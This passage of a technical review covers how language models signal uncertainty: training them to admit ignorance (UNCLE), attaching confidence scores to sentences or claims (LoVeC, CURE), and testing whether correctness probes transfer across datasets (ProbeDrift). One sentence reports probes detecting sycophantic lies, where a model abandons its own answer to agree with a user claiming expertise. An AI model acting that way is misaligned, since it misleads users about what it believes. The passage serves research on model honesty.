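The last row of the table suggests that even 0.65 may overstate what the trained probe contributes. The attention score, which measures patterns in how a model's attention heads connect tokens, was close to useless on trivia but almost equalled SAPLMA on biographies. If Yaldiz and colleagues had the model answer each question again, checking whether the new answer matched the claim could explain this, because that check gives every method some ability to spot errors. Suppose the new answer matches 70% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. The check would then have an AUROC of 0.65 without any predictor. Studies that test short-answer predictors this way should also report the score of the match check by itself.

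## Teaching models to admit ignorance in short answers, tested in long ones

A model can also express doubt in the answer itself, by writing "I'm not sure when she was born" instead of giving a date. Developers can use trivia questions to train models to do this. In the most direct test so far, models that learned to admit ignorance in short answers rarely did so in long ones, while models trained on long answers also admitted ignorance in short ones.

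### The same facts in both formats

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a test set for measuring whether a model admits that it doesn't know. It pairs about 4,000 long questions with more than 20,000 short ones, covering people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each long question asks for a paragraph about one subject and lists the facts to include, and each of those facts also has its own short question. SLAQ used a similar design to compare correctness, and small models got the same mark in both formats for about three facts in four.

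To test a model's knowledge, Yang and colleagues asked it each short question five times, with random sampling. They counted a fact as known to that model if at least one answer was right, and otherwise as unknown. They then had the model give both short and long answers, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. GPT-4o labeled each fact in the answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. People checked a sample of these labels and found mistakes in 3% to 5% of them.

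One of the long questions is about the film *V for Vendetta*. The reference answers below are real, but the model's results are invented.

| Requested fact | Reference answer | Right in five tries | Status | In the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 132 minutes | 5 | Known | Correct |
| Original language | English | 5 | Known | Correct |
| Producer | Joel Silver and three others | 2 | Known | Marked uncertain |
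| Award | Saturn Award for Best Actress | 1 | Known | Correct |
| Production designer | Owen Paterson | 0 | Unknown | Marked uncertain |
| Distribution format | Video on demand | 0 | Unknown | Incorrect |

The model states three of the four known facts correctly (75%) and marks one of the two unknown facts as uncertain (50%). Both rates matter because a model that marked every fact as uncertain would score 100% on unknown facts and 0% on known ones.

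"Unknown" is a rough label. GPT-4o might mark "DVD" wrong as a film's distribution format, although the film did come out on DVD. A model that gets a fact right in 30% of attempts also has a 17% chance of getting it wrong in all five attempts. The published rates imply that Llama-3-8B, before any training, got nearly a fifth of its "unknown" facts right.

### Before training

Yang and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Despite the instruction, no model marked more than 6% of its unknown facts as uncertain in either format. All ten stated known facts correctly less often in long answers than in short ones. GPT-4's rate was 87.2% in long answers and 95.1% in short ones, and Llama-3-8B's was 81.6% and 89.2%. The definition of "known" favours the short format, because Yang and colleagues used short questions to determine which facts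 each model knew.

Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 also placed their few hedges little better than at random. Of the facts that Llama-3-8B hedged in long answers, 41% were unknown to it, compared with about 39% of all the facts. For GPT-4 the figures were 14% and about 15%. Yang and colleagues conclude that open models express uncertainty more accurately than closed ones, but the open models also knew fewer of the facts, so even random hedges would have marked unknown facts more often.

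### Training on one format and testing on both

In the training experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For the short-answer data, they sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and taught the model to prefer a refusal unless all ten were right. For the long-answer data, they followed a method from *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which splits a long answer into claims, checks them, and produces two versions of the text. The preferred version keeps the correct claims and replaces the wrong ones with admissions of uncertainty. The rejected version hedges on the correct claims and states the wrong ones.

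The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers. The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−log σ(*β* [log(*p*(A) / *p*₀(A)) − log(*p*(B) / *p*₀(B))]).

Here A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one, *p* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, *p*₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, and *β* is a constant. The loss falls as A becomes more probable relative to B. Both formats had the same number of training examples, and none came from UNCLE. A third version of each model was trained on a mixture with 70% long answers.

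| Model and training | Unknown facts marked, long | Known facts correct, long | Unknown facts marked, short | Known facts correct, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 1.1% | 81.6% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama, short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 38.6% | 79.5% |
| Llama, mixture | 34.2% | 65.7% | 38.1% | 79.4% |
| Llama, long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Mistral, none | 2.2% | 78.9% | 3.5% | 89.7% |
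| Mistral, short answers | 10.8% | 79.5% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| Mistral, mixture | 43.1% | 61.2% | 28.1% | 81.9% |
| Mistral, long answers | 37.8% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 62.7% |

After training on short answers, Llama marked 13.4% of its unknown facts in long answers, compared with 40.7% after training on long answers. The long-trained model also marked 71.3% on short questions, far more than the short-trained model did. With no training and ten hand-written examples in the prompt, Llama marked 12.5% in long answers, so training on tens of thousands of short examples worked barely better there than the prompt alone.

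Mistral shows the same pattern, and its transfer from short to long answers may have been even weaker than the table suggests. A chart in the paper shows that Mistral, when trained on short answers, hedged on only 0.6% of all facts in long ones. To mark 10.8% of the unknown facts, as the table reports, it would have had to hedge on at least 4% of all facts.

### What the admissions cost

This caution also reduced the share of known facts that Llama stated correctly. After long-answer training, it fell from 81.6% to 57.6% in long answers and from 89.2% to 61.0% in short ones. The share of appropriate responses, in which the model either states a known fact correctly or marks an unknown one, hardly changed in Llama's long answers, going from 50.7% to 51.1%.

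Hedging on doubtful facts should make the remaining statements more reliable. After long-answer training, the share of Llama's firmly stated facts that were correct rose from 63.3% to 79.3% in short answers. In long answers, the model admitted ignorance more often, but this share fell from 58.0% to 51.5%. Yang and colleagues don't discuss the drop.

A model that hedges more overall will also hedge on more unknown facts, so a fairer comparison includes how often it hedges on known ones. The published rates for Llama imply roughly the following, where the AUROC treats each hedge as a yes-or-no prediction that the fact is unknown.

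| Trained on | Tested on | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts hedged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Short answers | 39% | 14% | 0.62 |
| Short answers | Long answers | 13% | 9% | 0.52 |
| Long answers | Long answers | 41% | 17% | 0.62 |
| Long answers | Short answers | 71% | 37% | 0.67 |

The asymmetry remains after this correction. Short-answer training taught Llama almost nothing about where to hedge in a long answer, while long-answer training worked at least as well on short questions as short-answer training did. (Mistral's published rates can't be used for the same calculation, because its correct and hedged known facts would add up to more than 100%.) Obeso and colleagues found a similar but milder asymmetry for error detectors.

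However, when Yang and colleagues raised the share of long examples in the training mixture from 10% to 90%, Mistral did worse on short questions, and its long answers improved at first and then declined.

### Why short training may not carry over

Yang and colleagues suggest that long answers are harder because a model has to deal with several uncertain facts at once, so a model that learns to do this handles short questions easily. That is plausible, but the two kinds of training also differed in other ways.

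The most important difference may be how the models have to admit ignorance. Short-answer training taught them to refuse a whole question, with sentences such as "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". A paragraph about a film rarely requires a complete refusal. The models need to give the director and the running time and hedge only on the production designer, which they never practised. They may have learned which facts they don't know without learning how to say so mid-paragraph. One could test this by training models on short answers that contain two facts and hedge on only one.

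The amount of supervision also differed because, as in the experiment by Obeso and colleagues, the numbers of examples were equal but the numbers of labels weren't. Some of the long training prompts also asked for biographies, which make up about a third of UNCLE.

The training rule for trivia may also explain part of the drop in marks on short questions. The training data marked a question as one to refuse even if the model had answered it correctly nine times out of ten, but the test counted a fact as "known" if just one of five answers was correct. A model that followed its training exactly would therefore lose marks by refusing questions it usually gets right.

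### When the two formats disagree

A model may hedge on a fact in one format and state it flatly in the other. Before training and after every kind of training, models more often hedged on a fact when asked about it alone and stated it flatly in the long answer than the reverse. One sentence in the paper says that most mismatches go the other way, with the model certain in the short answer and uncertain in the long one, but the chart it describes, the chart's caption and the results for larger models all contradict it.

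It is unclear how common this is, because the chart shows the short-trained Llama hedging on more than 40% of all facts in long answers, while the main results imply about 11%. But this mismatch is more worrying for readers than the reverse. The model may say it isn't sure when a company was founded if someone asks directly, but give a date with no warning if they ask for an introduction to the company.

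### A confidence score for each sentence

When a model replaces a fact with an admission of ignorance, the reader loses the fact, which may have been right. The model can instead state the fact and add a numerical confidence score. *LoVeC* trains Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to add a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence.

The training texts were roughly 5,600 answers on subjects people had raised in real chatbot conversations. In one version of the method, GPT-4o used retrieved evidence to rate how factual each sentence was. DPO then trained the model to prefer a copy of each text with GPT-4o's ratings as its confidence scores over a copy with random wrong scores. The sentences were identical in both copies, so the model could learn only from the scores.

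The other version used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. The main part of the reward for a sentence is

*f* log *c* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *c*),

where *f* is its factuality and *c* is the model's confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a mostly false sentence with *f* = 0.2, a confidence of 0.2 earns −0.50 and a confidence of 0.9 earns −1.86, so the reward punishes confident errors heavily.

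The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore data, which were not used in training. Every method scored the same fixed sentences. The correlation is the rank correlation between the scores and the factuality ratings, and a lower Brier score is better.

| Method | Rank correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a score, no training | 0.11 | 0.212 |
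| Agreement among sampled texts | 0.64 | 0.200 |
| Imitating rated texts | 0.56 | 0.166 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.66 | 0.090 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.65 | 0.085 |

LoVeC ranks the sentences only slightly better than agreement among samples does. Its main advantages are speed (about 20 times faster in one test) and better-calibrated scores. The calibration comparison is a little unfair to the sampling method, because its raw output measures agreement and was never meant as a probability. Combining the two methods raised the correlation on biographies to 0.73, so they seem to detect partly different errors.

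Some of the correlation also comes from distinguishing well-known people from obscure ones. Averaging the scores and ratings over each biography raised the correlation for DPO to 0.78.

Adding scores didn't make the models' answers noticeably more cautious. On the main test set, Llama's answers stayed at 131 to 134 words, and their average factuality went from 0.72 to 0.73 or 0.74. But a claim with a high score can still be false. In one printed example about *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case on expert testimony, the model gave 8 out of 10 to the claim that the ruling made a panel of scientific advisers responsible for assessing such evidence. The ruling gave that job to judges.

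### A confidence score for each claim

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train models to score each claim instead of each sentence. With their method, CURE, a model reasons about the question, lists the claims it could make, and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. It then writes its answer using only the claims that score at least 0.8.

The training has three stages. In the first, the model learns the format and how to produce relevant, checkable claims. The second uses DPO on pairs of outputs that make the same claims with different confidence, much as LoVeC does. The third uses GRPO to reward accuracy. A correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. This reward doesn't apply to the tokens that express confidence.

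Liu and Wang separated the last two stages because training failed when they rewarded accuracy and good confidence scores together. As the model's claims became more accurate, it learned to give nearly all of them high confidence scores, and about 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9.

CURE raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Part of this gain probably comes from leaving out doubtful claims, since a stricter threshold raises accuracy but also drops more true facts.

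Training had a mixed effect on the confidence scores. The AUROC for separating correct claims from wrong ones rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on LongFact and from 0.54 to 0.67 on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to produce errors. On biographies it fell slightly, from 0.69 for the untrained model's token probabilities to 0.68. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's good calibration there to uniformly low confidence on a hard task, but that can't explain its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The two models wrote different claims, so the comparison is inexact, but the training didn't make errors in biographies much easier to find. The probe that Han and colleagues trained on claims from long answers scored 0.74 on biographies by the same model.

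CURE helped Qwen3-4B more. The model's token probabilities were almost useless for predicting correctness before training. Its AUROC on biographies rose from 0.51 to 0.67, but even after training only about a quarter of the claims in its biographies were correct.

### Back to short questions

Liu and Wang report no test on short questions, but *LoVeC* includes one. On TriviaQA, the Llama trained on long-form text had an AUROC of 0.71 with DPO and 0.69 with GRPO. Agreement among sampled answers scored 0.73, and Rewarding Doubt, a method that trains the same model directly on TriviaQA, scored 0.86.

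The paper describes this as close to the trivia-trained method. That is generous for a gap of 0.15, although Rewarding Doubt had about 30 times as many training examples. How much the long-text training contributed is also unclear. The untrained model scored 0.50 in this test when asked for its confidence, but Yaldiz and colleagues got 0.76 on trivia by asking Llama-3-8B for its confidence. With a better prompt, the untrained model might have matched the trained one.

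This makes LoVeC weaker evidence than UNCLE that training on long text helps with short questions. It also leaves open whether training a model to give numerical scores on short questions helps it score long text. A fairly easy way to test this would be to have a model trained with Rewarding Doubt score the same fixed biographies that LoVeC was tested on.

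## Two thousand probes tested across datasets and answer lengths

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, varying the probes' inputs and training data, whereas most experiments on transfer move one kind of predictor between two kinds of text. Their test suite, ProbeDrift, released in April 2026 and revised in October, is the broadest test of transfer so far, and its results are the most discouraging. On answers longer than a phrase, probes did little better than chance unless they were trained on the same dataset. But those answers are much shorter than biographies, and the scores depend heavily on the grading method.

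### Five choices of training data

ProbeDrift has six test sets. TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage) have short answers. The other three have longer ones: XSum and CNN/DailyMail ask for summaries of news articles, and PubMedQA asks questions that come from biomedical research papers. For each test set, Stacey and colleagues chose 1,800 training answers in five different ways. When the test set is TriviaQA, the choices are:

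| Setting | Training answers |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 1,800 from TriviaQA |
| Leave-one-out | 200 from each of nine other datasets |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD, medical questions with long answers |
| Several datasets, another task | 600 from each of three sets of summaries |
| One dataset, another task | 1,800 from SamSum, summaries of chats |

The leave-one-out setting follows Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), who reported in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that their method generalized well in it. It is a fairly easy test, because the nine other datasets usually include some that resemble the one left out. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work on probes and found no two papers that had tested transfer on the same combination of datasets, so the papers' claims of robustness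 are hard to compare.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

Stacey and colleagues marked most answers with AlignScore, which automatically estimates, from 0 to 1, how consistent an answer is with a reference answer. AUROC doesn't work with graded marks, so they judged predictors by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). This involves rejecting answers one at a time, starting with those the predictor is least sure of, and averaging the marks of the remaining answers at each step. If the predictor is good, the worst answers are rejected first and the average rises quickly.

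Suppose four answers have marks of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.0. A predictor correctly gives the 1.0 answer the highest confidence score, but it scores the 0.0 answer above the 0.8 and 0.6 answers. Rejecting the lowest-confidence answers first therefore removes the 0.6 answer, then the 0.8, then the 0.0.

| Answers rejected | Average mark, perfect order | Average mark, this predictor | Average mark, random order |
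|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.825 | 0.675 | 0.6 |

The PRR is the predictor's gain over random rejection as a share of the largest possible gain:

PRR = (0.675 − 0.6) / (0.825 − 0.6) = 0.33.

A perfect order scores 1, a random order scores 0 on average, and an order worse than random scores below 0. When answers are marked only right or wrong, a PRR of 0.5 corresponds very roughly to an AUROC of 0.75. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some researchers measure only part of the curve. For example, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops after rejecting half of the answers, on the grounds that rejecting more would be impractical for most applications.

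### How far the probes carried over

The best trained method was a version of SAPLMA, the small neural network that Bakman and colleagues tested on biography claims. Here it takes the activations from the model's middle layer, averaged over all the answer's tokens. The table gives its PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the three test sets of each length. The last row is for the probability the model gave to its whole answer, which needs no training.

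| Training data | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, another task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, another task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (answer probability) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe performed considerably worse on new datasets than on the one it was trained on, but still well above chance. It slightly outperformed the answer's probability on its training dataset, but not on others. For a new kind of short question, the answer's probability is therefore a better predictor of correctness than an existing probe.

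Combining the probe with the probability gives a modest improvement. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each new answer's activations lay from those in the training data. They weighted the probe and the probability equally for the closest answers, shifted weight towards the probability as the distance grew, and gave the probe no weight for answers further out than half of the training data. On short answers, this scored 0.66 on the same dataset and 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting. It couldn't help with longer answers, where the probability was useless.

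None of the five settings isolates the effect of length. TriviaQA and MedQUAD count as the same task because both consist of questions, although TriviaQA's answers are a few words and MedQUAD's are long. This may be why training on MedQUAD alone did worse on short answers than training on three sets of summaries.

One comparison comes fairly close to the question of short and long answers, though. Probes trained only on summaries scored 0.35 on the short questions, 56% of the score of probes trained on the dataset they were tested on. In the other direction, Stacey and colleagues trained probes on six sets of questions, four of which have short or multiple-choice answers. These probes scored 0.12 on XSum and 0.05 on CNN/DailyMail, about 30% of the same-dataset level. Obeso and colleagues and the UNCLE experiment found the same asymmetry: predictors trained on long texts did better on short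 answers than the reverse. The evidence from Stacey and colleagues is weaker because the task changes along with the length.

Small differences between these scores probably mean little. On a smaller suite of SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, Stacey and colleagues trained the same probe on two and four times as much data. Its score after training on another task fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice the data, then rose to 0.32 with four times the data, for no obvious reason.

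### The marks matter as much as the probe

AlignScore takes little compute, but it compares an answer with one reference text, and an accurate summary can stress something the reference leaves out. Stacey and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5 mark the answers. The probe scored 0.33 on longer answers from its own dataset and 0.14 in the leave-one-out setting when GPT-5 did the marking, compared with 0.32 and 0.03 under AlignScore. A score of 0.14 is still poor but, unlike 0.03, it can be distinguished from chance.

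The choice of marks makes an even larger difference on PubMedQA, where Stacey and colleagues also varied the marks used to train the probe. The last column is for probes trained on summaries.

| Marks in training | Marks in the test | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
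| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

In the bottom two rows, a probe that learned GPT-5's marks predicted them very well (0.69) but was worse than random when scored against AlignScore. The two methods evidently disagree about which PubMedQA answers are good, so at least one of them is a bad measure of correctness on this dataset. They may disagree partly because some of Llama's answers are a bare "yes" or "no". AlignScore gives these low marks, while a judge that marks only correctness might give them full marks. This can't be the full explanation, since Stacey and colleagues found that telling these answers from the longer ones wasn't enough to score well.

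The third row is also evidence against the claim that probes fail on longer answers from datasets they weren't trained on. The probe trained only on summaries kept 67% of its same-dataset score on PubMedQA. The equivalent figure for short answers was 64% when GPT-5's marks were used for both training and testing. PubMedQA is only one dataset, and GPT-5 gave full marks to 77% of its answers and zero to only 5%, so the score may depend on a few bad answers. But AlignScore is likely responsible for some of the probes' apparent failure on longer answers.

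### Which activations carry over

The choice of layer matters little when a probe is trained and tested on the same dataset. Averaged over six models and the three datasets of the smaller suite, middle-layer probes scored 0.59 in this setting and last-layer probes 0.55. When the probes were trained on another task, the scores were 0.20 and 0.05. Many earlier papers used the last layer, and testing only on the training dataset would have given researchers little reason to avoid it.

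A likely reason is that the last layers turn activations into a choice of next token, so they contain a lot of information about wording, which differs between a quiz answer and a summary. A probe can rely on this information without performing worse until the wording changes. Middle layers aren't always best, since one of the six models, Qwen2.5 3B, did better with somewhat later layers.

The choice of tokens has a similar effect. The next table shows averages over Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same three datasets. Its last column averages the results from the leave-one-out setting and from training on another task.

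| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Stacey and colleagues conclude that different tokens of an answer contain complementary information. The last token's role also varies the most between datasets. It may be the end of a name in a trivia answer, and it is usually a full stop in a summary. Averaging across tokens makes the probe less dependent on any one position.

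The bottom row is a pre-generation score, like those of Kadavath and colleagues and of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. It did worst in both columns, which counts against using such scores to forecast errors on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The result is again milder with GPT-5's marks: a probe on the last prompt token averaged 0.33 for Llama in the two transfer settings, compared with 0.43 for the average over the answer.

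No layer, combination of tokens or type of probe that Stacey and colleagues tried with either model raised the leave-one-out score above 0.01 on PubMedQA's longer answers, when graded by AlignScore. More elaborate probes didn't transfer noticeably better than simple ones on any dataset.

### A signal that moves between datasets

A probe can fail on new data either because the activations contain no information about correctness or because they encode it differently than in the training data. Suppose two numbers summarized each answer's activations, and correct trivia answers had a high first number while correct medical answers had a high second number. A probe trained on trivia would use only the first number and do no better than chance on medical answers, but a probe trained on medicine would do well on them using the same activations.

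Stacey and colleagues found something similar. They reduced the activations to two numbers, chosen to best predict the AlignScore marks in the training data. When they fitted this reduction to PubMedQA, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the marks on new PubMedQA answers. When they fitted it to the nine other datasets, the correlation was 0.62 on those datasets but −0.07 on PubMedQA. The drop on TriviaQA was smaller, from 0.54 to 0.26. They conclude that the signal is still in the activations but lies in directions that a probe trained on other datasets doesn't use.

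That conclusion seems right, but "correctness" here is whatever AlignScore measures, which differs between datasets. A high score on TriviaQA means that the model gave the right answer, while a high score on XSum means that its summary agrees with a reference summary. The relation between activations and scores could therefore change across datasets even if the model represented truth the same way in all of them.

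*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of the same kind, using true and false statements. The study trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on any one kind worked on the others, but they scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including these lies, did well on every one. Poor transfer between two datasets therefore doesn't prove that they share no signal, because a probe trained on one may not have found it.

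Ying and colleagues could also predict transfer almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98) from the similarity of two probes' directions, *a* and *b*:

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is less remarkable than it sounds. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, and the test dataset's own probe was nearly always right, so any probe that agreed with it had to be nearly right too. The measure also requires a probe trained on the test dataset, so it can't tell a developer in advance whether a trivia probe will work on texts that nobody has labelled.

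Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind it was tested on. In the leave-one-out setting, Stacey and colleagues trained their probe on nine varied datasets, four or five of which had longer answers, but it still failed on the longer answers of the held-out dataset, as measured by AlignScore. Varied training data may not be enough if none of it is close to the texts the probe will be used on.

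### The conflict with Obeso and colleagues

Stacey and colleagues also ran the error detectors that Obeso and colleagues had released. The detectors had AUROCs of about 0.9 in the original tests on long texts, but in ProbeDrift their PRRs were around chance, at 0.01 on XSum, −0.01 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.05 on PubMedQA.

The two tests measure very different things. Answers in the three longer datasets average 37.5 words, about the length of two or three sentences in a biography. Two of the three datasets consist of summaries, where an error is usually a departure from the article in the prompt. Obeso and colleagues say their detectors don't target contradictions of a supplied text, and a summary can misreport an article without containing an invented name.

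The unit of scoring differs too. Stacey and colleagues treated the whole answer as one entity, so one suspicious token sets the score for the entire summary. If a summary includes an obscure surname that the model copied correctly from the article, the detector might flag the surname as it would in a biography, and the summary would rank as unreliable however good it was.

The clearest sign that the tests measure different things comes from the untrained methods, which a change of training data can't affect. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.76 on the entities in LongFact answers, but it averaged a PRR of 0.03 on ProbeDrift's longer datasets. None of the nine untrained methods in ProbeDrift averaged more than 0.10 there. Almost every method does badly on these datasets unless it was trained on the marks given to their answers, so a near-zero score is poor evidence that a particular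 detector has failed to generalize.

The detector probably had another problem too, because it scored only 0.37 on TriviaQA, although it had trained on TriviaQA questions and had an AUROC of 0.97 when Obeso and colleagues tested it. The filter on the trivia questions had made that test easier, but the answer's probability scored 0.69 on TriviaQA in ProbeDrift, so the questions there weren't too hard to rank. The main Llama model in ProbeDrift seems to be the base version, while Obeso and colleagues built their detectors on the version trained to follow instructions. Differences in the model or the prompt format could explain some of the drop. So could the layer, since the detectors read activations from near the end of the model, where Stacey and colleagues found the weakest transfer.

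The results of Obeso and colleagues are the more relevant of the two for biographies, which a quarter of the prompts in their LongFact++ test set ask for. On that test set, their linear probes had AUROCs of 0.87 for the 8B model and 0.89 for the 70B model. However, the training data included biographies, so these figures don't show how well a predictor trained only on short answers would work. They tested trivia-only probes on long texts using LongFact, which covers many topics.

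ProbeDrift contains no biographies, no texts with dozens of claims and no scores for individual claims, so it can't establish that a trivia-trained probe would fall to chance on a biography. KEEN is some evidence against that, because its scores carried over well from short questions to biographies longer than anything in ProbeDrift. KEEN's questions and biographies both depended on what the model could recall about a named subject, whereas a trivia question and a news summary have much less in common. Changing the task may therefore harm transfer more than changing the length.

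ProbeDrift does establish that a high score on a probe's own dataset is almost no guide to its score on another. A developer who tests a probe on held-out trivia questions learns very little about whether it will do well or badly on biographies. Adding biographies to ProbeDrift as a seventh test set would be fairly simple, because the PRR accepts graded marks and factual precision could replace AlignScore.
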